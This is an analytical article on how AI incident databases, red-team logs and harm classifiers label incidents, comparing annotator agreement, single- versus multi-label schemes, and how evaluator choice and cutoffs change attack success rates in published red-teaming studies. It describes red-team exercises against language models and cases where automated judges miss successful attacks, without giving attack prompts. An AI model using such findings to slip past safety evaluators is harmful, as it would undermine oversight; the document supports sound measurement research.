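Two CSET annotators classify every incident independently, and the AI Incident Database publishes each annotator's labels separately. Its *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, for example, has the same fields as the page for annotator 1. Users can therefore see where the two annotators disagreed, which few incident datasets allow. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They give no agreement coefficient, and no one seems to have published an analysis of agreement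 between the separate files.

Such an analysis would be worthwhile and take little work, but the analyst would need to find out whether peer review changed CSET's annotations before they were published. If reviewers persuaded annotators to change their answers, the published labels will agree with each other more than the original ones did.

### GMF's "known" and "potential"

GMF records what a system was for, what technology it used and why it failed technically. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for news reports that leave out most of the technical detail. An annotator:

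1. selects the passages that support a label,
2. marks the label "known" if it is nearly certain, or "potential" if it is merely likely,
3. writes down the reasoning.

An incident can have several labels of each kind. The first 41 incidents averaged 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes of failure, so recording only one primary cause would have discarded almost three causes per incident. About 51 per cent of all the labels were marked "potential", meaning they were informed guesses rather than established facts. Keeping only the established facts would have discarded about half the labels, and keeping every label without the "potential" mark would have presented guesses as facts.

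"Potential" labels are less suitable for counting. When a report lacks technical detail, annotators are guided by the labels on earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. This is a sensible way to guess, but if the first few face-recognition incidents were labeled "distributional bias", later annotators will see that label and may be more inclined to use it again. A high count could then partly reflect earlier annotators' judgments. GMF also has no fixed list of categories, so an old incident may lack a label only because nobody had created that label yet.

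The GMF taxonomy fits some incidents badly. Paeth and colleagues point out that people can do harm with a deepfake even if nothing went wrong technically. The cloned-voice scam may therefore have no cause of failure to record, which is different from having one that nobody has discovered.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in the news. The software groups articles about the same event, and a language model fills in the type of harm, the severity and other details. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an unusual majority vote, in which each article is classified as an incident or a hazard and the event takes the most common classification. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard.

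Voting across articles protects the record against one misclassified article, but articles can contain different evidence, unlike annotators who have all seen the same material. If two early articles warn about a faulty system and a third reports that it has injured someone, the third has the most information but its label is outvoted. News outlets also copy one another, so several articles can amount to one judgement.

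*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) lists separate fields in the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository for ethical issues, external harms, consequences and responses, among others. An entry can therefore record both an ethical issue and a harm, whether or not each field allows more than one label.

Researchers who reuse these databases often add single-label rules of their own. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD monitor. They assigned each incident one harm to an individual, one harm to the wider population and one primary failure, defined as the failure most directly implicated in the harm. In one case, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for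 a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the system's lack of reliability as the primary failure, even though they describe the model's error as ordinary and attribute the incident's severity to the school's escalation procedure. They also mention that no human checked the alert before the police responded, but they don't count this contributing failure.

The main rules compare as follows:

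| Scheme | Field | If several answers fit | Forces one label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Risk Repository | Causal fields | "Other" | Yes |
| MIT Risk Repository | Domain and subdomain | Most appropriate category | Yes |
| MIT Incident Tracker | Domain, subdomain, causal fields, EU risk level | The model selects one | Yes |
| MIT Incident Tracker | Severity | Separate ratings for ten types of harm | No |
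| AI Incident Database | Actors, harmed parties, systems | Several tags | No |
| AI Incident Database | Date | First available date in a fixed order | Yes |
| CSET | Questions about harm | Separate answers, often including "maybe" | One per question, but several harms can be "yes" |
| GMF | Goals, methods, failures | Several labels, each "known" or "potential" | No |
| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard | Most common classification among the articles | Yes |
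| Jiao and colleagues | Failure | The most direct one | Yes |

### The Incident Tracker pilot

Language models now do much of this labelling. In June 2026, MIT published a pilot study of the Tracker that compared eight models' labels with human consensus labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on the consensus labels. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common.

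For the two taxonomies with ordered levels, MIT measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings. A disagreement between 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. For the other three taxonomies, MIT used the percentage of exact matches.

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Models' results with the original prompt |
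|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (ten per incident) | Several models met or beat the human baseline, a kappa of 0.31 |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four of the eight models had a negative kappa; the human baseline was 0.56 |
| Causal | 30 (three per incident) | All eight models beat the human baseline |
| Domain | 10 | Most models were close to the human baseline |
| Subdomain | 10 | Models below the baseline missed it by about one incident |

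(The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. The Tracker uses it to sort systems into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk.)

The reviewers' kappa of 0.31 for severity is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's lenient scale, so it is a low standard for a model to beat. MIT suggests that the reviewers disagreed partly because they had different levels of experience, the reports were incomplete and the ratings required judgement. The 100 severity ratings cover only ten incidents, so they provide less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would.

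Ten incidents are too few to distinguish models that perform similarly. If a model gets eight out of ten right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

MIT also ran every model three times on each incident. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent across runs, averaging 94 per cent over the five taxonomies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69 per cent. But Haiku was one of the three models that beat the severity baseline most clearly, so consistency did not reliably predict agreement with the reviewers.

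To improve the EU results, MIT had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially where the models disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

That result is the weakest part of the pilot, because MIT revised and tested the prompts on the same ten incidents. Opus wrote the clarifications in response to mistakes on those incidents, so the final score mainly reflects how well the prompt now fits them. Trying several prompts also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. A prompt with a true accuracy of 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. If six such prompts are tested and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does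 so is 67 per cent. MIT's prompts shared much of their wording, so the real effect was probably smaller. MIT acknowledges the problem and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later tests.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has the same problem with a larger sample. After the researchers refined the prompt, agreement between a model and their consensus rose from a kappa of 0.76 to 0.97, but they measured both figures on the same 100 incidents. It is harder to overfit a prompt to 100 incidents than to ten, though 0.97 is still likely too high.

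The workplace study allows more than one category per incident. The model rated each of 171 work tasks from 0, if the article didn't mention the task, to 3, if the task was exposed to AI and involved in the incident. MIT suggests a similar approach for the Tracker, scoring each of the seven domains for relevance instead of choosing one.

### Why agreement with a consensus is easier

MIT concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline. But the human baseline is the agreement between two individual reviewers, while the models' scores are their agreement with a consensus. The two measures would differ even if the models and the reviewers were equally accurate.

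Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model that is also right 80 per cent of the time would agree with a perfect answer key 80 per cent of the time. It would beat the human baseline of 68 per cent by 12 percentage points, even though it is no more accurate than the reviewers. A less accurate model, right only 68 per cent of the time, would match the baseline. If half the correct answers are "yes", the reviewers' kappa with each other is 0.36, and the kappa between the 80 per cent model and the answer key is 0.60.

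The gap grows with more categories because two people who are both wrong are less likely to choose the same wrong answer. With seven domains and errors spread evenly over the six wrong ones, the reviewers would agree about 65 per cent of the time, while the model would still score 80 per cent.

A consensus label is not a perfect answer key, of course, since it keeps any mistake that both reviewers made. How much easier the models' test is depends on how well the reviewers resolve the cases on which they differ. For the yes-or-no question:

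| When the reviewers disagree | Consensus is correct | Reviewers agree with each other | Equally good model agrees with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion always finds the right answer | 96% | 68% | 78% |
| Discussion is no better than a coin toss | 80% | 68% | 68% |

The pilot didn't measure how good the discussions were, so the size of the models' advantage is unknown. But that advantage can't explain the poor results on EU risk levels, where half of the models scored below chance even though they had the easier test.

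A fairer method is to measure how often the model agrees with each reviewer's original labels, then compare the average with how often the reviewers agree with each other. In the example, both figures would be 68 per cent. MIT collected the reviewers' independent labels before the discussion, so it could make this comparison without new annotation.

### Other studies of agreement

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how companies, courts and others respond to AI incidents, using a taxonomy of 32 response types. Two human annotators and GPT-5-mini each assigned up to five types to each of 300 records under the same instructions. The Jaccard index (1 minus the Jaccard distance) was 0.66 between the two annotators, 0.76 between the model and the first annotator, and 0.81 between the model and the second.

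This is better evidence for the model than MIT's pilot, because the comparisons are alike and the sample is much larger. If errors are independent, the pattern suggests that the model was closer than either person to a common understanding of the categories. For instance, if two people are each right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and a model is right 90 per cent of the time, the model would agree with each person 74 per cent of the time, while the two people would agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time.

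For this test, the annotators labelled lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the articles, and did not read the articles themselves. An action that GPT-5-mini missed or distorted would not lower the agreement between annotators, because everyone worked from the same list. In a separate check, another model judged 86.7 per cent of 375 extracted statements to be faithful to the source.

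The study also shows how much a result depends on the measure. All of these figures describe the same two people labelling the same 300 records:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Records with identical sets of labels | 27% |
| Jaccard index | 0.66 |
| Cohen's kappa, pooled over the 32 types | 0.76 |
| Matching yes-or-no decisions (300 records × 32 types) | 95% |

The last figure is high because most types don't apply to most records, and every type that both people leave out counts as a match. Kappa discounts many of those matches, and the Jaccard index excludes them all. A researcher could therefore describe the same agreement as excellent or poor, depending on which measure they report.

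A smaller study found a model less reliable. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, and three of them used it to tag five incidents. Agreement among the three, measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Agreement with ChatGPT was about 0.55, and Bieringer and colleagues advise using language models only to support human annotators. The three people disagreed most about harm, which the team links to two of them having much less background than the third.

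It is tempting to line up such results and conclude that some taxonomies are clearer than others:

| Study | Task | Incidents | Measure | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Severity of ten types of harm | 10 | Weighted kappa | 0.31 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Up to five of 32 types of response | 300 | Jaccard | 0.66 |
| Jiao and colleagues | One primary failure | 150 | Alpha | 0.67 |
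| Bieringer and colleagues | Open tags on security incidents | 5 | Jaccard | 0.71 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm categories | 150 | Alpha | 0.73 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Involvement of work tasks, 0 to 3 | 100 | Kappa | 0.89 |

The order means very little. The Jaccard index does not correct for chance, and the other coefficients correct for it in different ways. Bieringer and colleagues used only five incidents and tested people who had helped write the taxonomy. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Deciding whether an article mentions a work task is much easier than rating the severity of damage to democratic norms, one of the Tracker's ten types of harm. Even the two results from Jiao and colleagues, which share a sample and a coefficient, come from different questions. Jiao and colleagues found the lowest agreement where the boundaries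 between categories are contested, such as between improper and malicious use, and they treat all findings about failures as provisional.

Engineers can reach high agreement on a narrow question. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted service outages into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and configuration errors. After revising the rulebook, the researchers relabelled 31 incidents and reported about 90 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.89. With four categories, 90 per cent agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.87, so one of the two figures is slightly off. Outages usually leave technical records that point to a cause, while newspaper stories about scams rarely include such evidence.

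High agreement can also hide ambiguity that a database ought to record. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer and the paper's author each assigned 20 incidents to one of six classes and agreed on all 20 (kappa = 1.00). But the engineer had identified four of the incidents as structurally ambiguous. When a model invented legal citations, for example, the scheme had one class for the mechanism, hallucination, and another for the consequence, legal liability, and both people labelled by consequence.

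The paper presents this agreement as strong evidence that the taxonomy is unambiguous, but it seems to be better evidence that the two people broke ties in the same way. The engineer had seen only the class definitions but had written work that the paper cites, so the two may well think alike. A third person who labelled by mechanism could follow the definitions just as faithfully and disagree. The 20 labels don't record any of this, so readers have to consult the annotator's comments to find out which four cases were ambiguous.

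### Uncertainty that relabelling cannot remove

Better rules and annotators would improve many of these labels, but some questions can't be answered from the evidence. Paeth and colleagues describe several such questions from their work on the AI Incident Database.

An incident may have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the problematic parts of the algorithm entered the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. Editors can't easily decide whether this was one incident or a separate incident for each family. Two annotators who follow the same fallback rule could agree on a date even though the start of the harm is still uncertain.

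Causation raises a different difficulty. Saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened if the system had behaved differently, and nobody can observe that alternative. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the database from facts that are unattainable for anyone. The name of the voice-cloning system in the minister's case may be unavailable, since a court could still order its disclosure. If the provider has deleted its logs, what the system did may be unattainable. Mandatory reporting would help only with unavailable facts.

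Intangible harm is often uncertain even when the facts are known. In one incident in the database, YouTube reportedly recommended content about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election result. Paeth and colleagues think this could endanger society, but they can't tell whether any individual who saw the recommendations was harmed. More generally, annotators find it hard to decide whether an intangible harm definitely occurred or only had some chance of occurring, and they can't record that doubt in a yes-or-no field.

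Databases can mark uncertain cases. CSET has a field for whether a date is an estimate, and GMF has "potential" labels. Jiao and colleagues left the individual harm blank for 112 of their 1,331 incidents, or 8.4 per cent, because the reports did not support any category. They also flagged incidents where a serious harm was plausible but unconfirmed. Cohen's kappa for those flags was 0.58, so the annotators often disagreed about which cases were uncertain.

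## How red-team logs record success and type of harm

A red-team log usually gives each attempt one label for whether it succeeded and another for the kind of harm it concerned. Researchers use the success labels to calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful, and use this rate to compare models or test a new safeguard. They count the harm labels to see which kinds of harm a model is most likely to produce.

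Many attempts are neither a clear success nor a clear failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that the story is false. The model did roughly what it was asked, but the headline would probably mislead nobody. A rater who scores attempts from 0 to 4 might give this attempt a 1 or a 2.

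To calculate a success rate, the researcher then has to choose the lowest score that counts as a success. If five attempts score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the success rate is 60 per cent with a cutoff of 2, 40 per cent with a cutoff of 3, and 20 per cent with a cutoff of 4.

### Anthropic's review of 1,000 transcripts

In an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to behave badly. The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. To get a yes or no, the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as a success.

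| Raters | Scale | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Yes or no | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Yes or no | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues describe their kappa of 0.49 as poor to fair agreement. Attackers considered about 35 per cent of all their attempts successful. If the reviewed transcripts had a similar share of successes, that kappa would mean that two raters gave the same yes-or-no answer about 77 per cent of the time.

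Agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.49 when the researchers applied the cutoff to the ratings they already had. Fleiss' kappa counts every mismatch equally, however close the two ratings are. If four raters give a transcript 3, 3, 4 and 4, only two of the six pairs of raters match, but all six match after the cutoff is applied. If the ratings are 2, 2, 3 and 3, two pairs match both before and after. The cutoff therefore removed disagreements about degree and kept the ones about whether the attack had succeeded.

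It also removed the difference between a 0 and a 2, so a flat refusal and a partly harmful answer both became "no". An agreement coefficient for ordinal ratings could have allowed for near misses while keeping that distinction.

Leaving out the attackers raised agreement further, to 0.55. The attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve and may have wanted to believe they had succeeded. The reviewers could also discuss examples in a shared chat channel, and Krippendorff warns that this kind of contact can inflate agreement.

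Each reviewer could choose up to two of 20 topic tags for the type of harm. This is a multi-label scheme, but a reviewer who saw three harms still had to leave one out. "Other" was a common choice, and Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed list of tags was unlikely to cover everything.

According to its datasheet, the public dataset includes the attacker's rating of each attempt and, for the reviewed transcripts, one list of up to six tags. The datasheet doesn't list the reviewers' success ratings. Anyone who downloads the data gets only the attacker's success rating, though including attackers' ratings lowered agreement, and can't tell which transcripts the reviewers disagreed on.

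### Eight evaluators and the same 1,040 responses

Researchers now often use software to judge whether an attack succeeded. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluating model. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also often reused existing datasets, along with the definitions and categories of harm in them.

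Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They put 520 harmful requests to two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using the same attack method. Eight automatic evaluators judged the 1,040 responses. One searched for phrases typical of refusals, three were safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different prompts. The first author also labelled every response.

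| Evaluator | Llama-2 success rate | Llama-3 success rate | Kappa with human labels | Successes missed | Successes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
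| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10, and they split on the other 112. Humans labelled at most three of the 918 as successes, because Llama Guard 3 missed only three of the human-labelled successes. A plain "no" is a good label for the unanimously rejected responses, and collecting several opinions on each would waste money.

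The 112 contested responses were 11 per cent of the total but included 39 of the 48 human-labelled successes. The overall success rate would be 1.0 per cent if all eight evaluators had to label a response a success, and 11.7 per cent if one was enough.

The share of contested responses was low partly because this attack rarely worked, and flat refusals are easy to judge. Wan and colleagues also tried a second attack, which worked far more often. The success rates the evaluators recorded for that attack on Llama-3 ranged from 65.8 to 97.1 per cent, so the evaluators with the lowest and highest rates must have disagreed on at least 31 per cent of the responses.

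The success rate also depended on the cutoff. One prompt had GPT-4o score harm from 1 to 5. Counting a 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only a 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3 per cent. The cutoff made much less difference to the 0-to-10 scores because most of them were close to 0 or 10, and the rates stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent.

The evaluator's 4.6 per cent success rate matches the human rate exactly, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 16 of the 48 human-labelled successes and counted 16 other attacks as successes. Anyone using its labels to study the successful attacks, or to count them by type of harm, would therefore get a rather different set.

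Two evaluators also ranked the models in opposite orders. Llama-2 was more vulnerable according to the HarmBench classifier's labels, and Llama-3 was more vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation's. Only the second difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. By the human labels, the models had 22 and 26 successes, a difference that could easily be chance. The other six evaluators put the two models within a percentage point of each other. When the real difference is this small, how an evaluator labels a few dozen contested responses can decide the ranking.

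The ranking of two attacks depended much less on the evaluator when the difference between them was large. The second attack's success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first's, depending on the evaluator, so a researcher who only needs to know which of the two works better could use any of the eight.

### Different criteria and plain mistakes

Some of these disagreements come from different ideas of harm. Given another request for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o prompts treated it as parody. Either label can be right, depending on whether the researcher is measuring if the model complied or if its answer could hurt someone.

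Other disagreements are mistakes under any sensible criterion. OpenAI Moderation judged the response without seeing the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Of the 34 Llama-3 responses that it flagged and the human annotator did not, 32 contained a refusal phrase, and most of those answered requests about bombs or other weapons. Averaging such verdicts with the others would only add noise.

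The two causes can occur in the same tool. OpenAI Moderation also missed 35 human-labelled successes, 23 of which were responses to requests for misinformation, a category it lacks. The reversed ranking also had more than one cause. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look worse mainly by flagging refusals, while the HarmBench classifier made it look better mainly by rejecting fake news and fake reviews that the human annotator had counted as successes. Some of those rejections may reflect a stricter standard.

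All these counts of missed and added successes depend on one person's labels. For requests about weapons or hacking, the annotator counted an answer as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news or insults only if they could cause harm. Another annotator could reasonably require plausible harm in every case, and a different evaluator might then agree best with the labels. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one explicit reference rather than as the truth.

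The annotator could mark a response "unsure" and return to it, but eventually labeled every response a success or a failure. Some responses were hard to verify. Someone who can program can tell whether a piece of code would run, but may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history is made up. Ganguli and colleagues had the same problem with requests that required knowledge of chemistry or weapons, and suggested letting crowdworkers mark them. Readers could then identify the transcripts that need an expert, which they can't do when a guess is recorded like any other label.

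Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with their values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes prompts with the same meaning but different wording whose harm ratings differed by 100 points. A rater with a settled view of the content should give both versions about the same score. Showing raters a few such pairs is an easy way to find out how much of their disagreement reflects their values and is worth keeping.

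### When two success rates can be compared

A success rate is usually evidence for a broader claim, such as "model A is safer than model B". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates support such a claim under two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate estimate its quantity well. They compare a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

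Studies can break the first condition by counting differently. In one published comparison, the new method had a success rate of 89 per cent and the older one 31 per cent. But the researchers gave the new method 392 responses per request and judged the one that looked most harmful, while the older method got a single response. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent.

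A success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or goals. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4 per cent, from a public challenge run with the UK's AI Security Institute. But the challenge had 22 models and 44 target behaviours, so there were at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour, with an average of at least 64 successes each. The share of combinations broken at least once could be close to 100 per cent.

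The type-of-harm label can also cause problems. Chouldechova and colleagues examined requests meant to violate AI companies' policies. Of the ten requests in the category for political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. If a model answered all ten, the red team's success rate in that category would be 100 per cent, although only one answer would be a clear violation.

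For the second condition, they give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example, two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
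| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Expected success rate | 46% | 60% |

(The TPR and FPR are the only values that fit the other rows.) System B looks much less safe only because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on its answers. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal this.

In Wan and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI Moderation counted some failed attacks as successes, judged against the human labels. It did so for 2.2 per cent of the failed attacks on Llama-2 and 6.9 per cent of those on Llama-3. Because nearly all the attacks failed, these errors were enough to make Llama-3 look twice as vulnerable as Llama-2.

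A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them. For system B, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives the true success rate of 50 per cent. But estimating those error rates requires a sample of correctly labelled responses from each system, and therefore an agreed definition of success. In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, every response either meets that definition or does not. This suits a company measuring how often its model breaks a written policy, but it suits the pirate story less well if the researcher has no reason to prefer one criterion. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting results under more than one evaluator, which at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of evaluator.

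Logs often contain too little detail for researchers to make such corrections after the fact, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study.

### What public exercises have released

Several recent public exercises have published mainly totals. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers tests for cultural bias by participants from nine Asian countries. In the in-person round, participants flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335, or 60 per cent. For the regional languages, each country had one appointed annotator, so the report has no second opinion to check those decisions against.

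The report divides the successes among five categories of bias, with shares that add up to 100 per cent, although participants had said beforehand that the categories overlap. In Indonesia, regional bias is closely tied to ethnicity, and in Thailand people associate rural areas with less education. The scoring may also have affected the shares, because teams earned bonus points for finding bias in at least four categories. A participant whose example fitted two categories had a reason to enter it under the one the team still lacked.

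*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot test of seven AI applications in which NIST, the US standards institute, let annotators express doubt. When asked whether an application had violated its guardrails, annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (NIST, 2025). Another 223 annotations had no answer because of the annotator's response to an earlier question. Excluding those, the violation rate is 25 per cent if none of the doubtful cases was a violation and 40 per cent if all of them were. The table published after a calibration step has 49 "yes", 218 "no" and no doubtful cases, but it covers far fewer annotations, so readers can't tell from the totals how the doubtful cases were resolved.

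Even a confident "yes" in this pilot could mean either that an application released prohibited content or that it withheld permitted content, since both counted as guardrail violations. A safeguard that is too weak would therefore get the same label as one that is too strict. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes a plan to publish the conversations, which would let other researchers label the two failures separately.

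The best example of releasing individual judgements comes from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people submitted images from AI systems that they considered unsafe. Five reviewers trained in safety policy then checked each image:

| Reviewers who chose "unsafe" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 1,768 | 447 | 219 | 196 | 281 | 2,308 |

Reviewers mostly agreed with one another, as in Wan and colleagues' experiment. For 78 per cent of the images, either all five reviewers chose "unsafe" or none did. But for about a third of the images, no reviewer agreed with the submitter. The share of unsafe images is 44 per cent if all five reviewers must agree, 53 per cent by majority vote, and 66 per cent if one reviewer is enough.

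In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 of these images, favouring those on which the reviewers had disagreed, and had 637 people from varied backgrounds rate them. They released the individual ratings, about 20 to 30 or more per image. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, but that figure is a poor guide to images in general because the sample favoured contested ones.

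Raters scored how harmful they found each image and, separately, how harmful others would find it. They could also answer "unsure", and raters who were unsure of their own view had to give a reason, such as a poor-quality image or a lack of cultural context. Later users of the data can therefore pick out the images that raters lacked the cultural context to judge, and send only those to someone who knows the culture.

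## What single labels do to the training and testing of harm classifiers

Most current harm classifiers can assign several harm labels to one message, so they preserve more information about the types of harm than many incident databases do. But they usually give a single verdict on whether the message is safe, and engineers often use majority votes to train and test them on that verdict. The classifier therefore learns little about how many people would disagree with the majority.

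### Safe or unsafe, which harm, and how certain

A classifier can report whether a message is harmful, which harms it involves, and how certain the classification is. Llama Guard 4, Meta's latest safeguard model, reports the first two. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if the content is unsafe, lists the violated categories on the next. For a transcript of the cloned minister's message, it could list both defamation and non-violent crimes, which include scams.

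The written answer has no field for certainty, but developers who use the previous version can recover some of it. According to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the probability of the first token (the first piece of text the model writes) serves as a score for "unsafe", and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. But the whole message gets a single score, which can't show that the scam is certain and the defamation doubtful.

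OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists three separate outputs for the company's moderation model: an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a score for each category. The scores run from 0 to 1 and represent the model's confidence. OpenAI advises developers to treat them as signals, not as an automatic decision to block.

A score of 0.8 for violence doesn't necessarily mean that 80 per cent of people would call the message violent. OpenAI's published evaluation doesn't show whether it does, because it reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That measure depends only on how the scores rank the messages, so it would stay the same if OpenAI squared every score, turning 0.8 into 0.64.

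Two widely used training datasets also allow several harm labels per item. In the first, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked pairs of questions and chatbot answers against 14 categories, which the paper describes as not exclusive. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. In the larger release, each pair received 3.34 annotations on average, and the crowdworkers agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 81.68 per cent of the time. They also rated their own confidence.

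The second, NVIDIA's *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), lets annotators assign several risk categories to an item or mark it "Needs Caution" if it is ambiguous. A defensive system could then block the ambiguous items, and a permissive one could let them through.

| Classifier or dataset | Safe or unsafe | Which harm | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | One verdict | Any of 14 categories | Nothing in the written answer |
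| OpenAI Moderation | One overall flag | Yes or no for each of 13 categories | A score for each category |
| BeaverTails | One label | Any of 14 categories | Annotators' confidence, from 0 to 3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Safe, unsafe or "Needs Caution" | Any of 21 named categories, or "Other" | "Needs Caution" |

Many developers take their categories from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, whose first version lists 12 hazards. A list like this doesn't determine how many labels an item gets, but developers can still lose information by merging hazards. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that groups the 12 hazards into seven categories, so that each has enough training examples. Its output is multi-label, but one category covers sexually explicit content, sexual crimes and child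 sexual abuse material. To compare results with AILuminate, the developers expand each category back into its original hazards, so a flag for an explicit story about adults expands into all three. They call this step lossy. (The classifier does always give child abuse material the maximum severity.)

Other developers have replaced the safe-or-unsafe verdict. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for systems that handle both text and images, instead uses five ordered levels of safety, along with 15 harm categories.

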